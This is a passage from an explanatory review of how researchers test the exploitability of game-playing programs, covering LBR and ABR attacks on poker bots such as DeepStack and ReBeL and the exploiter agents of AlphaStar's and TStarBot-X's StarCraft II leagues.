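Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 copies of LBR at a time on each 24-core computer. A batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. At that rate, a test of 100,000 hands would take one computer 40 to 80 hours, or at most about 2,000 core hours. Brown and Sandholm used about a thousand times as many core hours to compute Baby Tartanian8's strategy.

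### What LBR won

Each test used 50,000 deals, and each player played every deal from both seats. Lisý and Bowling varied which bets LBR could make and in which rounds. In tests marked "last two" in the table, LBR only checked or called until the fourth public card appeared. The 56 bet sizes were an all-in bet (all the chips a player has left) and 55 bets sized relative to the pot. These started at 5% of the pot, and each was 15% larger than the one before, up to about 95 times the pot.

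The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g with 95% confidence intervals.

| LBR's options | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold, call | Last two | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | – |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
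| The bot's own bet sizes | Last two | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | – | – |
| 56 bet sizes | All | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Every row is a legal way to play, so the highest figure in each column is the best lower bound on that bot's exploitability. Act1 has the lowest of these bounds, and even the bottom of its confidence interval is 3,180 mbb/g. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, so each of the four bots would have lost less than a quarter as much to this well-informed opponent by always folding.

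Most of the fold-or-call figures are below 750, but that benchmark is too high for an attacker that cannot bet. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a later poker program, reports that this version of LBR won only 250 mbb/g against a player who folds to any bet and otherwise checks. That player gives up its small blind every other hand, but in the big blind it faces no bet and checks to a showdown. The four bots lost between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g to the same attacker, so LBR can win a considerable amount just by knowing when to call and when to fold.

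Slumbot finished above Act1 in the competition. Lisý and Bowling say that Slumbot also won its direct match against Act1, while Moravčík and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable in direct play. Neither account is a reason to think Act1 was harder to exploit, yet LBR, in its best setting against each bot, won about 700 mbb/g less from Act1 than from Slumbot. LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so a better attack might reverse the order.

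The Slumbot figures apply only to the 2016 version. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reran LBR on a newer Slumbot after its developer confirmed that the strategy differed from the one Lisý and Bowling had tested.

### Why LBR wins more when it waits

Giving LBR more opportunities to bet often made it win much less. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, it won 574 mbb/g with 56 bet sizes in every round, but 4,675 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. The pattern was the same against Slumbot, the 2013 Hyperborean and Act1, though the difference was much smaller for Act1.

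A true best response could never do worse with more options, because it could ignore them, but LBR takes whatever looks best one action ahead. Early in a hand, that is often a large bet. Lisý and Bowling say this can backfire because LBR may commit its chips before it has much information about the opponent's cards, or make the opponent fold before the pot has grown. Moravčík and colleagues make the related point that the bot's later mistakes lose it more when the pot is larger.

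LBR can win less by betting early, as Lisý and Bowling found when they tested it against a player who calls every bet regardless of the cards. LBR could make pot-sized and all-in bets, and it went all-in as soon as it was more likely than not to win. Some of these hands became underdogs when later cards appeared, but the chips were already in the pot. LBR won about 34,000 mbb/g this way and 49,000 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, close to the 50,000 that a best response would win. Against a player choosing legal actions at random, waiting raised its winnings from 39,100 to 80,700.

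Moravčík and colleagues also report a version of LBR that waited only until the flop to bet. It could use the 56 bet sizes there but could only fold or call afterward. It won 983 mbb/g from the 2014 Hyperborean and 1,227 from Slumbot, which is more than LBR won from either by betting in every round but far less than it won by betting only in the last two.

In *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020), LBR also did better against a strategy learned by a neural network when LBR could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all-in. The researchers called this counter-intuitive. Anyone using LBR therefore has to try several sets of options, because a poor result for LBR with one set is little evidence of how exploitable the bot is.

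### Errors from cards and errors from bets

Lisý and Bowling knew the bet sizes in the two Hyperborean abstractions. When LBR used only those sizes, the bots never had to translate a bet, and LBR still won 4,743 and 4,789 mbb/g. Because the bots had nearly reached equilibrium in their abstract games, Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses entirely to card abstraction. Giving LBR all 56 sizes added 319 mbb/g against the 2013 version and nothing against the 2014 one.

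The researchers did not know the exact bet sizes in Slumbot's and Act1's abstractions, so they limited LBR's bets to pot-sized and all-in, which abstractions almost always include. LBR still won 4,020 milli-big-blinds per hand against Slumbot and 2,597 against Act1.

To test bet abstraction separately, they used Full Cards, which distinguishes every possible hand but can only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Moravčík and colleagues report that the strategy takes up almost 2 terabytes and needed about 14 years of processor time. This was possible only because each player started with 100 big blinds instead of the competition's 200.

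| LBR's options against Full Cards | Rounds | Translation | LBR's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | Not needed | −424 ± 37 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | Not needed | −536 ± 87 |
| 56 bet sizes | All | Hard | 1,607 ± 76 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | Hard | 2,403 ± 87 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | Soft | 1,981 ± 224 |

When betting was limited to its own four actions, Full Cards was very hard to beat, and even a full best response would have won only 90 mbb/g. With unfamiliar bet sizes, LBR won up to three times what it could win from a player who always folds. It did not need all 56 sizes, and won 1,849 mbb/g with the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and the all-in bet. Soft translation reduced Full Cards' losses a little.

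Lisý and Bowling conclude that card abstraction made the competition bots considerably more exploitable than bet abstraction did. The results with the bots' own bet sizes support this, since LBR won thousands of mbb/g without making the bots translate any bets. The contribution of bet abstraction is less certain because LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability and depend heavily on when it bets. The difference between two of these bounds therefore doesn't measure how much translation adds to exploitability. In the one case where the researchers also calculated a full best response, LBR fell short of it by 626 mbb/g.

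Developers could not fix the problem by removing card abstraction. Full Cards kept every card distinct, which used so much memory that it left room for only two bet sizes, and LBR could exploit it by betting amounts between them. Adding bet sizes would have meant grouping cards again. Lisý and Bowling thought that closely approximating equilibrium in full no-limit hold'em would need a substantially different approach.

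## Later poker programs and what a failed attack shows

Moravčík and colleagues built DeepStack to compute its strategy each time it has to act, starting from the real pot and public cards, instead of precomputing one for the whole game. LBR lost to it in every setting they tried, and several later programs have similar results. But a failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, and some of these tests would have missed weaknesses that LBR had already exposed in other programs.

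### How DeepStack avoids translating bets

At each turn DeepStack solves the rest of the hand from the current position, plays one action and discards the solution, a method the researchers call continual re-solving. It carries only two lists from one decision to the next. The first is its own range, the probability that it would have played this way with each hand it could hold. The second is how much the opponent could expect to win from this point with each hand the opponent could hold.

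DeepStack uses the opponent's list because a strategy that looks good in the current position may reward the opponent for having played to reach it. In the calculation, the opponent gets a random hand and can either take the listed amount or play on. DeepStack runs CFR, usually for 1,000 iterations, to find a strategy that gives the opponent as little reason as possible to play on.

After its own action, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's list with the amounts it calculated for that action. When a new public card appears, it switches to the amounts calculated for that card. It changes neither its range nor the opponent's list after the opponent acts, so it never has to match the opponent's bet to one in a stored strategy. If the opponent bets twice the pot, the next calculation starts with that bet in the pot, whereas the older bots would have continued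 with the wrong pot size.

Before the flop and on the flop, solving all the way to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round. Neural networks estimate what each hand is worth after that. The researchers trained one network on 10 million random positions following the fourth public card, and another on 1 million positions following the flop. Once the fourth public card is out, DeepStack calculates to the end of the hand.

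Chess programs also stop their search early and substitute an estimate, but they need only one number for each position. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why one number is not enough when information is hidden. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a win or loss counts double if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against that strategy, all three moves earn zero on average. A player who looks one move ahead and uses these values will see no difference between the moves, and may conclude that always playing rock is fine. DeepStack's networks avoid this by taking both players' ranges as input, so the estimates change whenever the strategies do.

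Moravčík and colleagues proved an upper limit on the exploitability of continual re-solving. If the estimates are off by less than ε and each calculation runs for *T* iterations, exploitability is below

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. To act in under five seconds on one graphics card, however, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. The researchers acknowledge that this shortcut voids the guarantee. They needed an experiment to find out how exploitable the actual program was.

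### LBR against DeepStack

A best response can only be computed against a fixed strategy. DeepStack computes its strategy during play, but that strategy still counts as fixed because the same situation always produces the same probabilities. However, DeepStack must re-solve for every bet that LBR considers, so a single decision with 56 bet sizes could take several minutes.

The researchers tried four sets of options for LBR. In one it could only fold or call. In two others it could also bet in the last two rounds, using either pot-sized and all-in bets or all 56 bet sizes. In the fourth it could use the 56 sizes on the flop and then only fold or call, which tested DeepStack in the round where it depends most on its networks. LBR lost more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack in all four settings, although it had won in all four against the 2014 Hyperborean, Slumbot and Act1.

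The paper's supplement lists 10,000 hands for a related test, in which the researchers varied the bet sizes DeepStack considered. LBR lost 479 mbb/g when DeepStack considered fewer sizes and 406 when it considered more. LBR's loss to the default version, 383 ± 219, is also the result given for the main test, so that test presumably used 10,000 hands too. Each test of the competition bots had used 100,000.

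The comparison with Full Cards, the bot that kept every card distinct but knew only two bet sizes, is the best evidence that re-solving fixed the translation problem. When LBR could only fold or call, it did equally badly against both programs, losing 424 mbb/g to Full Cards and 428 to DeepStack. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 from Full Cards and lost 775 to DeepStack. (Full Cards played with 100 big blinds and DeepStack with 200, so the comparison is not exact.)

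Moravčík and colleagues say LBR may have failed either because an attacker must look further ahead to find DeepStack's weaknesses, or because DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than the older bots. They say the experiments do not prove DeepStack flawless.

Brown and colleagues point out that DeepStack had never defeated an earlier top program, despite more than a million core hours of training. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) later built their own version of DeepStack, which beat Slumbot by 103 mbb/g over 100,000 hands. In a separate test, it won 93 mbb/g with 1,000 CFR iterations per decision but lost 224 mbb/g with 500. How well a re-solving program plays evidently depends on how long it calculates during play, so an LBR result applies only to the settings tested.

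### LBR results for later programs

Brown and colleagues' program, Modicum, lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand wherever the lookahead stops. It defeated two earlier top programs using only a four-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which searches during self-play training as well as in matches. When an opponent makes an unfamiliar bet, ReBeL adds that bet to its calculation. LBR lost 881 mbb/g against ReBeL. It had to check or call in the first two rounds and could make pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two.

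The same paper compares ReBeL with earlier programs, but its table has no LBR figure for Modicum or Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon program that beat four leading professionals in 2017. For Libratus it lists only match results, with wins of 63 mbb/g against Baby Tartanian8 and 147 mbb/g against the professionals. Libratus used a precomputed strategy for the first half of each hand and solved only the second half in real time, so an LBR test with unusual early bets would have been especially informative.

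*Student of Games* (2021) describes a single program, first called Player of Games, that plays chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. LBR lost 434 mbb/g to it but was allowed only to fold or call. In training, the program considered only four or five actions at a time, out of as many as 20,000. Because LBR could not bet, its loss does not show how well the program handles bets outside that selection.

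Li and colleagues also tested a program that plays directly from a neural network, without search. They trained it by self-play in three days on one server. LBR lost more than 335 mbb/g to it over 40,000 hands.

The table lists these results. ReBeL's margin is one standard deviation, or about ±184 at 95% confidence. The other margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

| Program | LBR's options | Rounds in which LBR could bet | LBR's result (mbb/g) |
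|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Fold, call | None | −428 ± 87 |
| DeepStack | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | −383 ± 219 |
| DeepStack | 56 bet sizes | Last two | −775 ± 255 |
| DeepStack | 56 bet sizes | Flop only | −602 ± 214 |
| ReBeL | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | −881 ± 94 |
| Student of Games | Fold, call | None | −434 ± 9 |
| Li and colleagues' self-play program | Not stated | Not stated | Below −335 |

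### What a negative score proves

A negative LBR score proves nothing about a program's exploitability, because exploitability is never below zero. A larger loss for LBR also doesn't mean that the program is harder to exploit, because the size of the loss depends on how well the program punishes LBR's particular mistakes. LBR lost about 500 mbb/g more to ReBeL than to DeepStack with the same options, a gap too large to be chance, but this doesn't show that ReBeL is harder to exploit. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker who always plays scissors breaks even against the perfect player but loses 0.1 per game to the weaker player, who favours rock.

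LBR also has to win back what its own crude play loses before it shows a profit. Against Full Cards, it fell 626 mbb/g short of a full best response when both could make only pot-sized and all-in bets. There is no particular reason to expect the same shortfall against DeepStack, but if it were the same, a best response limited to those bets would win about 240 mbb/g, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win.

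A failed attack can be evidence that a program lacks a weakness if the attack usually works on programs that have it. LBR with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds won thousands of mbb/g from every program Lisý and Bowling tested that used a card or bet abstraction. LBR failed against DeepStack, so DeepStack probably doesn't have flaws of the same kind and size. LBR cannot plan a bluff over several rounds, so its failure is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only such a plan would exploit.

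By this standard, the Student of Games result is the least informative of those with known settings. LBR limited to folding and calling beat all four competition bots, so the test can detect some serious flaws. But it lost nearly as much to Full Cards, which did very badly against unfamiliar bet sizes, as it did to Student of Games. Li and colleagues accept that LBR's failure does not prove their program flawless, but they still credit the program with low exploitability, which a single loss by LBR doesn't support.

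ReBeL has better evidence from a smaller game, a version of hold'em in which both players automatically check or call through the first two rounds. The researchers calculated ReBeL's exploitability exactly for one set of four public cards. ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole of that game. Top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. The measurement covers only the last two rounds and the standard bet sizes.

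They did the same for small versions of the bluffing game Liar's Dice. With ReBeL's usual search method, the upper bounds on its exploitability ranged from 0.015 to 0.024 across the four versions. CFR applied to the whole game reached an exploitability of 0.001 or 0.002 in three of them, so the search left a measurable gap that matches against other programs might not have revealed.

### A learned attack

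If LBR fails because it looks only one action ahead, the natural next step is an attacker that searches further. Timbers and colleagues developed one called approximate best response (ABR), which doesn't rely on poker knowledge and also works in other games.

ABR keeps the victim's strategy fixed and chooses each action as follows:

1. It draws a hand for the victim from the exact probabilities implied by the victim's strategy and its actions so far. This is the same range that LBR tracks.
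2. It plays the hand forward in simulation. The victim follows its known strategy, and the attacker favours actions that did well in earlier simulations or that its neural network recommends.
3. If the simulation reaches the end of the game, ABR records the result. If it reaches a new position first, the network estimates the result instead.
4. It repeats this with freshly drawn hands, 800 times in the card and dice games, and chooses its action according to how often the simulations tried each one.

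ABR groups the simulation results by what the attacker can see, so it chooses one plan for all the hands the victim might hold. After each game, it trains the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result. These learned estimates replace LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again.

Timbers and colleagues first tried ABR on games small enough to compute the best response exactly. They report NashConv, the best response's total winnings from both seats. In Leduc poker, ABR with a neural network won 4.07 of a possible 4.74 against random play and 4.46 of a possible 4.78 against an agent trained with A2C. In Liar's Dice, it won 94% of the maximum against random play and 97% against an A2C agent. A version that stored a separate value for each situation instead of using a network won 97% of the maximum against random play in Liar's Dice and nearly all of it in Leduc.

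In Leduc, calculating the exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while ABR takes 150 seconds. The researchers recommend ABR only where the exact calculation is infeasible.

### ABR and LBR on simple hold'em strategies

Timbers and colleagues then tested both attackers against three simple hold'em strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The figures are again totals over both seats, in big blinds.

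| Victim | Found by ABR | Found by LBR | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Plays at random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

Both attackers win all they can from the player who always folds, since the best response is to bet. Against random play, ABR wins almost all of what is available and LBR less than two thirds. Timbers and colleagues explain that winning the rest requires planning several actions ahead. LBR does better against the player who always calls because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right for that opponent. ABR has to learn the same thing from experience and misses nearly a third of the winnings.

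The paper calls the game limit hold'em in the table's caption but no-limit hold'em in the text. The numbers fit limit hold'em, since half of 2.33 big blinds is 1,165 mbb/g, almost exactly the 1,163 that Johanson and colleagues calculated for a player who always calls in that game. In the no-limit game with 200 big blinds, a best response to such a player would win about 50,000 mbb/g. The results therefore show that ABR can work in a large poker game, but they do not test a no-limit program, let alone a strong one.

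They also show that a failure by ABR would have to be interpreted carefully. ABR missed a large part of the available winnings against about the simplest opponent imaginable. The researchers found that the number of simulations had a massive effect on its performance, so it might fail only because the search was too small. ABR can also fail because it never wins and so has nothing to learn from, which is how the researchers explain its failure to beat a chess program that had trained for longer.

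Running ABR on a program like DeepStack would also be slow, because the program would have to re-solve every time the search simulated its reply. At a few seconds per re-solve, 800 simulations could take most of an hour for one decision, and the attacker would have to play many thousands of hands to train its network.

### Searching against a fixed opponent

Researchers have also used the methods of the new poker programs to build attackers. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* describes an attacker that searches ahead to a limited depth, much as DeepStack does, but tries to win as much as possible from a known opponent. The researchers report that it outperforms LBR on poker. Testers can therefore give a program that has beaten LBR a harder test without training an ABR attacker from scratch.

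*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) shows how to reduce the computation this kind of search needs when the goal is to measure exploitability. It treats the opponent as fixed both before and beyond the depth limit, so the attacker needs only one backward pass through the part of the game it is searching, while the earlier method repeats the calculation with CFR. The attacker can also start from just the situations that are possible given its own cards. A program like DeepStack has to consider every hand either player might hold, because it is looking for a strategy that holds up against an opponent who adapts.

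## The exploiter agents of the AlphaStar league

In limit hold'em, researchers made programs harder to exploit by training them against a best response. Nobody can compute a best response in StarCraft II, a strategy video game, so DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar against opponents that learned to beat it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of agents called the league. Nine of its twelve learning agents were exploiters, which trained only to beat other members of the league and did not need to play well against anyone else.

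AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank on the game's official server. Two groups at Tencent later rebuilt the league with less computing power and found that AlphaStar-style exploiters had trouble finding weaknesses as training went on.

### StarCraft II and its cycles

Each of the two players starts with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, research technologies, and train and command an army, all in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different buildings and units. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is preparing. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

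Each type of unit is strong against some units and weak against others, so strategies can beat one another in a circle. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, which beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent trained by plain self-play can therefore cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat each one soon after it stops using it.

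One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of its versions approaches an equilibrium if the agent finds a best response each time. DeepMind reports that this was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. It compares its solution to practising with friends, where a good partner doesn't have to beat everyone, as long as they expose the flaws in their friend's play.

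All the agents in the league began as copies of networks trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. These imitation agents outranked 84% of human players. Later training penalized every agent for departing from the imitation agent's choices.

This head start was essential. In a smaller experiment, an agent that learned without human data reached an Elo rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used all the human data. The game's "very easy" computer opponent was rated 418. The exploiters therefore started from human play when they searched for weaknesses, and the penalty discouraged them from going far beyond it.

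### Three types of agent

For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time, each agent stored a frozen copy of itself as a new opponent for the others. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 of these copies.

| Type | Opponents | When it stores a copy | When it restarts as the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | Current main agents (35% of games), all stored players (50%), and past main exploiters and stored main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
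| Main exploiters (3) | Current main agents, and sometimes their stored versions | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After every copy |
| League exploiters (6) | All stored players | After beating all players in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind intended to use after training. The main exploiters searched for weaknesses in those agents, while the league exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. A main exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games spent half its time against older versions of the main agents, which gave it opponents it could learn to beat.

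An agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had about 22 hours (4 × 10⁹ steps) to find a way to beat the main agents before it stored a copy and started again. The restarts encouraged variety, since a new attempt might lead to a different strategy. Han, Xiong and colleagues calculated in *TStarBot-X* (2020) that a league exploiter restarted about every two days on average.

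Each exploiter used 32 of Google's machine-learning chips and played 16,000 games at a time. During training, a second network that estimated the exploiter's chances of winning also received the opponent's view of the game. The attack was still legal because the exploiter chose its actions without that network, using only what a player in the game could see.

Agents learned much better with the extra information. Vinyals and colleagues tested their learning method by training an agent against a fixed mixture of ten early league exploiters. The agent won 82% of its games when the second network could see both sides and only 22% when it could not. A researcher who had tried only the version without this information could easily have concluded that the ten exploiters were hard to beat.

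### Playing the hardest opponents more often

Training against every stored player equally often wastes games on opponents the agent almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to the agent's results against them. Write *x*_B for the agent's win rate against stored player B. PFSP chooses B with probability

*f*(*x*_B) / Σ_C *f*(*x*_C),

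where the sum runs over all the players it could choose. The usual weighting is

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*,

where *p* is a positive number. An opponent that the agent always beats gets a weight of zero, and a larger *p* concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents.

Suppose the agent has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With *p* = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.5. The hardest opponent therefore gets 0.9/1.5 = 60% of the games. The table compares this with other weightings.

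| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The last column shows an alternative weighting that favours opponents near the agent's own level. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used it because an agent may learn little from an opponent that beats it nearly every time.

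Prioritising hard opponents matters most when a strong counter-strategy is rare. Suppose an agent trains against a league of 100 stored players. It beats 99 of them 90% of the time but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. It could raise its win rate against the exploiter to 50% by giving up half a percentage point against each of the others. If it plays all 100 equally often, the change loses 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 points of its average win rate and gains 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, so the agent does better on average by leaving the weakness alone.

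With *p* = 1, the exploiter's share of the games rises from 1% to 8.3%. The same change now loses about 0.5 points and gains 3.3, so training now favours fixing the weakness. With *p* = 2, the exploiter gets 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the difference as one between maximising the average result and approximately maximising the worst one. Exploitability depends on the worst result, although here that covers only opponents already in the league.

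The AlphaStar team also compared several ways of choosing opponents without exploiters. The table gives each agent's Elo rating and its lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
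| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was only 21 rating points behind the best method, but it usually had at least one past version that it could no longer beat. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two methods.

### What adding exploiters did

To find out what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained three smaller leagues. These experiments used one map, only Protoss agents, and 10¹⁰ steps. The first league had only main agents, the second added main exploiters, and the third had all three types.

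| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Each rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to a 67% win rate by the paper's rating formula, or 76% by the approximation printed beside it. The formula has *e* where the usual Elo formula has 10, so a given lead implies a lower win rate than it would in chess. The test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, so a league that trained with such exploiters had practised against similar opponents.

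Relative population performance compares two whole leagues, using the win rate of every agent in league A against every agent in league B. Each side chooses an agent to play, possibly at random, without knowing the other's choice. The relative population performance of A is its expected win rate when both sides choose according to a Nash equilibrium, so 50% means the leagues are evenly matched.

Here is a case with two agents in each league. The numbers are the win rates of A's agents.

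| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 90% | 30% |
| *a*₂ | 40% | 60% |

At equilibrium, league A plays *a*₁ a quarter of the time and wins 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 40 = 52.5% of games against *b*₁ and 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 52.5% against *b*₂, so B gains nothing by favouring either. League B plays *b*₁ three eighths of the time, so each of A's agents wins 52.5% of its games. A's relative population performance is therefore 52.5%.

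If a third agent, *b*₃, is added to league B, and *a*₁ beats it only 10% of the time and *a*₂ only 20%, league B will always play *b*₃ and league A will always answer with *a*₂. A's relative population performance then drops to 20%, although its agents have not changed. They already had this weakness, but no agent in league B could exploit it until *b*₃ was added.

Vinyals and colleagues say that relative population performance measures exploitability, but it detects only weaknesses that the rival league can already exploit. Nash averaging has the same limitation. A score of 62% puts no upper limit on how often a new attacker could win, and the paper's figure doesn't show which rival league was used for the three percentages. Still, the large gains suggest that exploiters gave a league strategies that main agents did not discover by playing one another.

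These experiments covered only the early part of training. At the full league's speed, 10¹⁰ steps take a little over two days, and the full league trained for 44 days. The experiments also don't show whether exploiters were the best use of the hardware. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed for training. In the full league, exploiters used three quarters of that computation.

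### What the exploiters found

Vinyals and colleagues tracked which units the Protoss agents built over the 44 days. The exploiters moved quickly through different combinations of units, while the main agents did not. According to DeepMind, agents trained simply to win tend to narrow their play because some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent concentrates on those, and the neglected ones then look worse for lack of practice. An exploiter could make a neglected strategy work well enough to beat a main agent that had not prepared for it.

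The exploiters' strategies often had weaknesses of their own. Vinyals and colleagues counted the non-transitive cycles in the league, in which each of three players beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

Part of this difference comes from the number of exploiters. If a quarter of the 900 stored players were main agents, the same share as among the twelve learners, groups of three with at least one exploiter would outnumber groups of three main agents by about 64 to 1. But cycles with at least one exploiter outnumbered cycles of only main agents by about 15,000 to 1, so exploiters were much more prone to cycles.

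Newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and older exploiters. At each stage of training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated an equilibrium mixture of all the players stored by then. Recent players received most of the weight, which suggests that the main agents were improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. One player entered the mixture when the league stored it on day 20 but had dropped out by day 25, when newer agents were better in every respect. But all these results come from games among the league's own members, so they can't reveal a weakness that no member had learned to exploit.

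### Why the main exploiters won less over time

The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and they may well be right. But the main agents never restarted, while a main exploiter was reset to the level of the imitation agent after at most about 22 hours. On day 40 it had the same amount of time to catch up as on day 1, but its opponent was much stronger. It could have failed because it ran out of time, even if the main agents still had serious weaknesses.

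Han and colleagues also noticed in the published results that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents later in training. They argue that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. The league exploiters continued to improve even though they also restarted from time to time.

A second test didn't depend on the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to follow 17 strategies selected by hand, such as early flying units or the cannon rush, a surprise attack in which a Protoss player builds gun towers next to the opponent's base. The main agents never met these agents in training. Over time, the main agents beat a growing proportion of them, where beating one meant winning more than 80 games out of 160. (The figure's caption describes the proportion the other way round, but the axis label and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

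This is better evidence of general robustness than the main exploiters' decline, because the test strategies stayed the same throughout. But it doesn't measure exploitability, because the 17 agents never trained to beat the main agents. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. The test had included a cannon rush, so doing well against one version of a strategy evidently didn't guarantee doing well against a better version.

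### TStarBot-X: a smaller league

Han and colleagues at Tencent built a StarCraft program called TStarBot-X using far less hardware than DeepMind, whose AlphaStar league had generated training data about 73 times as fast. Han's team trained only Zerg agents on a single map.

They began with a small copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the league as a whole used few types of unit. Training the exploiters for as many steps as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, a restarted exploiter could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training continued.

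Han and colleagues trained six additional versions of the imitation agent, each on human games featuring a particular unit or plan, such as an early attack with workers. Some exploiters then started from one of these specialists, so they began with a promising strategy instead of having to discover it by trial and error.

The researchers also let some exploiters continue from earlier ones. When such an exploiter finished a training period, its successor started from a previous exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, or from its original imitation agent if none qualified. The researchers had also tried continuing from whichever exploiter did best against the main agent. When the training periods were too short, this method filled the league with strong but similar opponents and disrupted the main agent's training.

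In a one-week comparison, the main agents trained with the new exploiters clearly outperformed those from the AlphaStar-style league, as measured by relative population performance. The new league as a whole did only slightly better. Each new exploiter had half as many graphics processors as an exploiter in the AlphaStar-style league, so the main agents' improvement didn't come from more hardware per exploiter.

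The longest run lasted 57 days and also used hand-written rules and another training technique, so its results don't isolate the effect of the exploiters. In this league, unlike AlphaStar's, the exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent until the end. On the last day, the main agent could beat all but a few of the 583 stored agents more than half the time, and the exceptions were among the newest exploiters. These exploiters may have won more often than AlphaStar's because they never had to start so far behind the main agent, rather than because this main agent was less robust.

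### ROA-Star: exploiters with an assigned strategy

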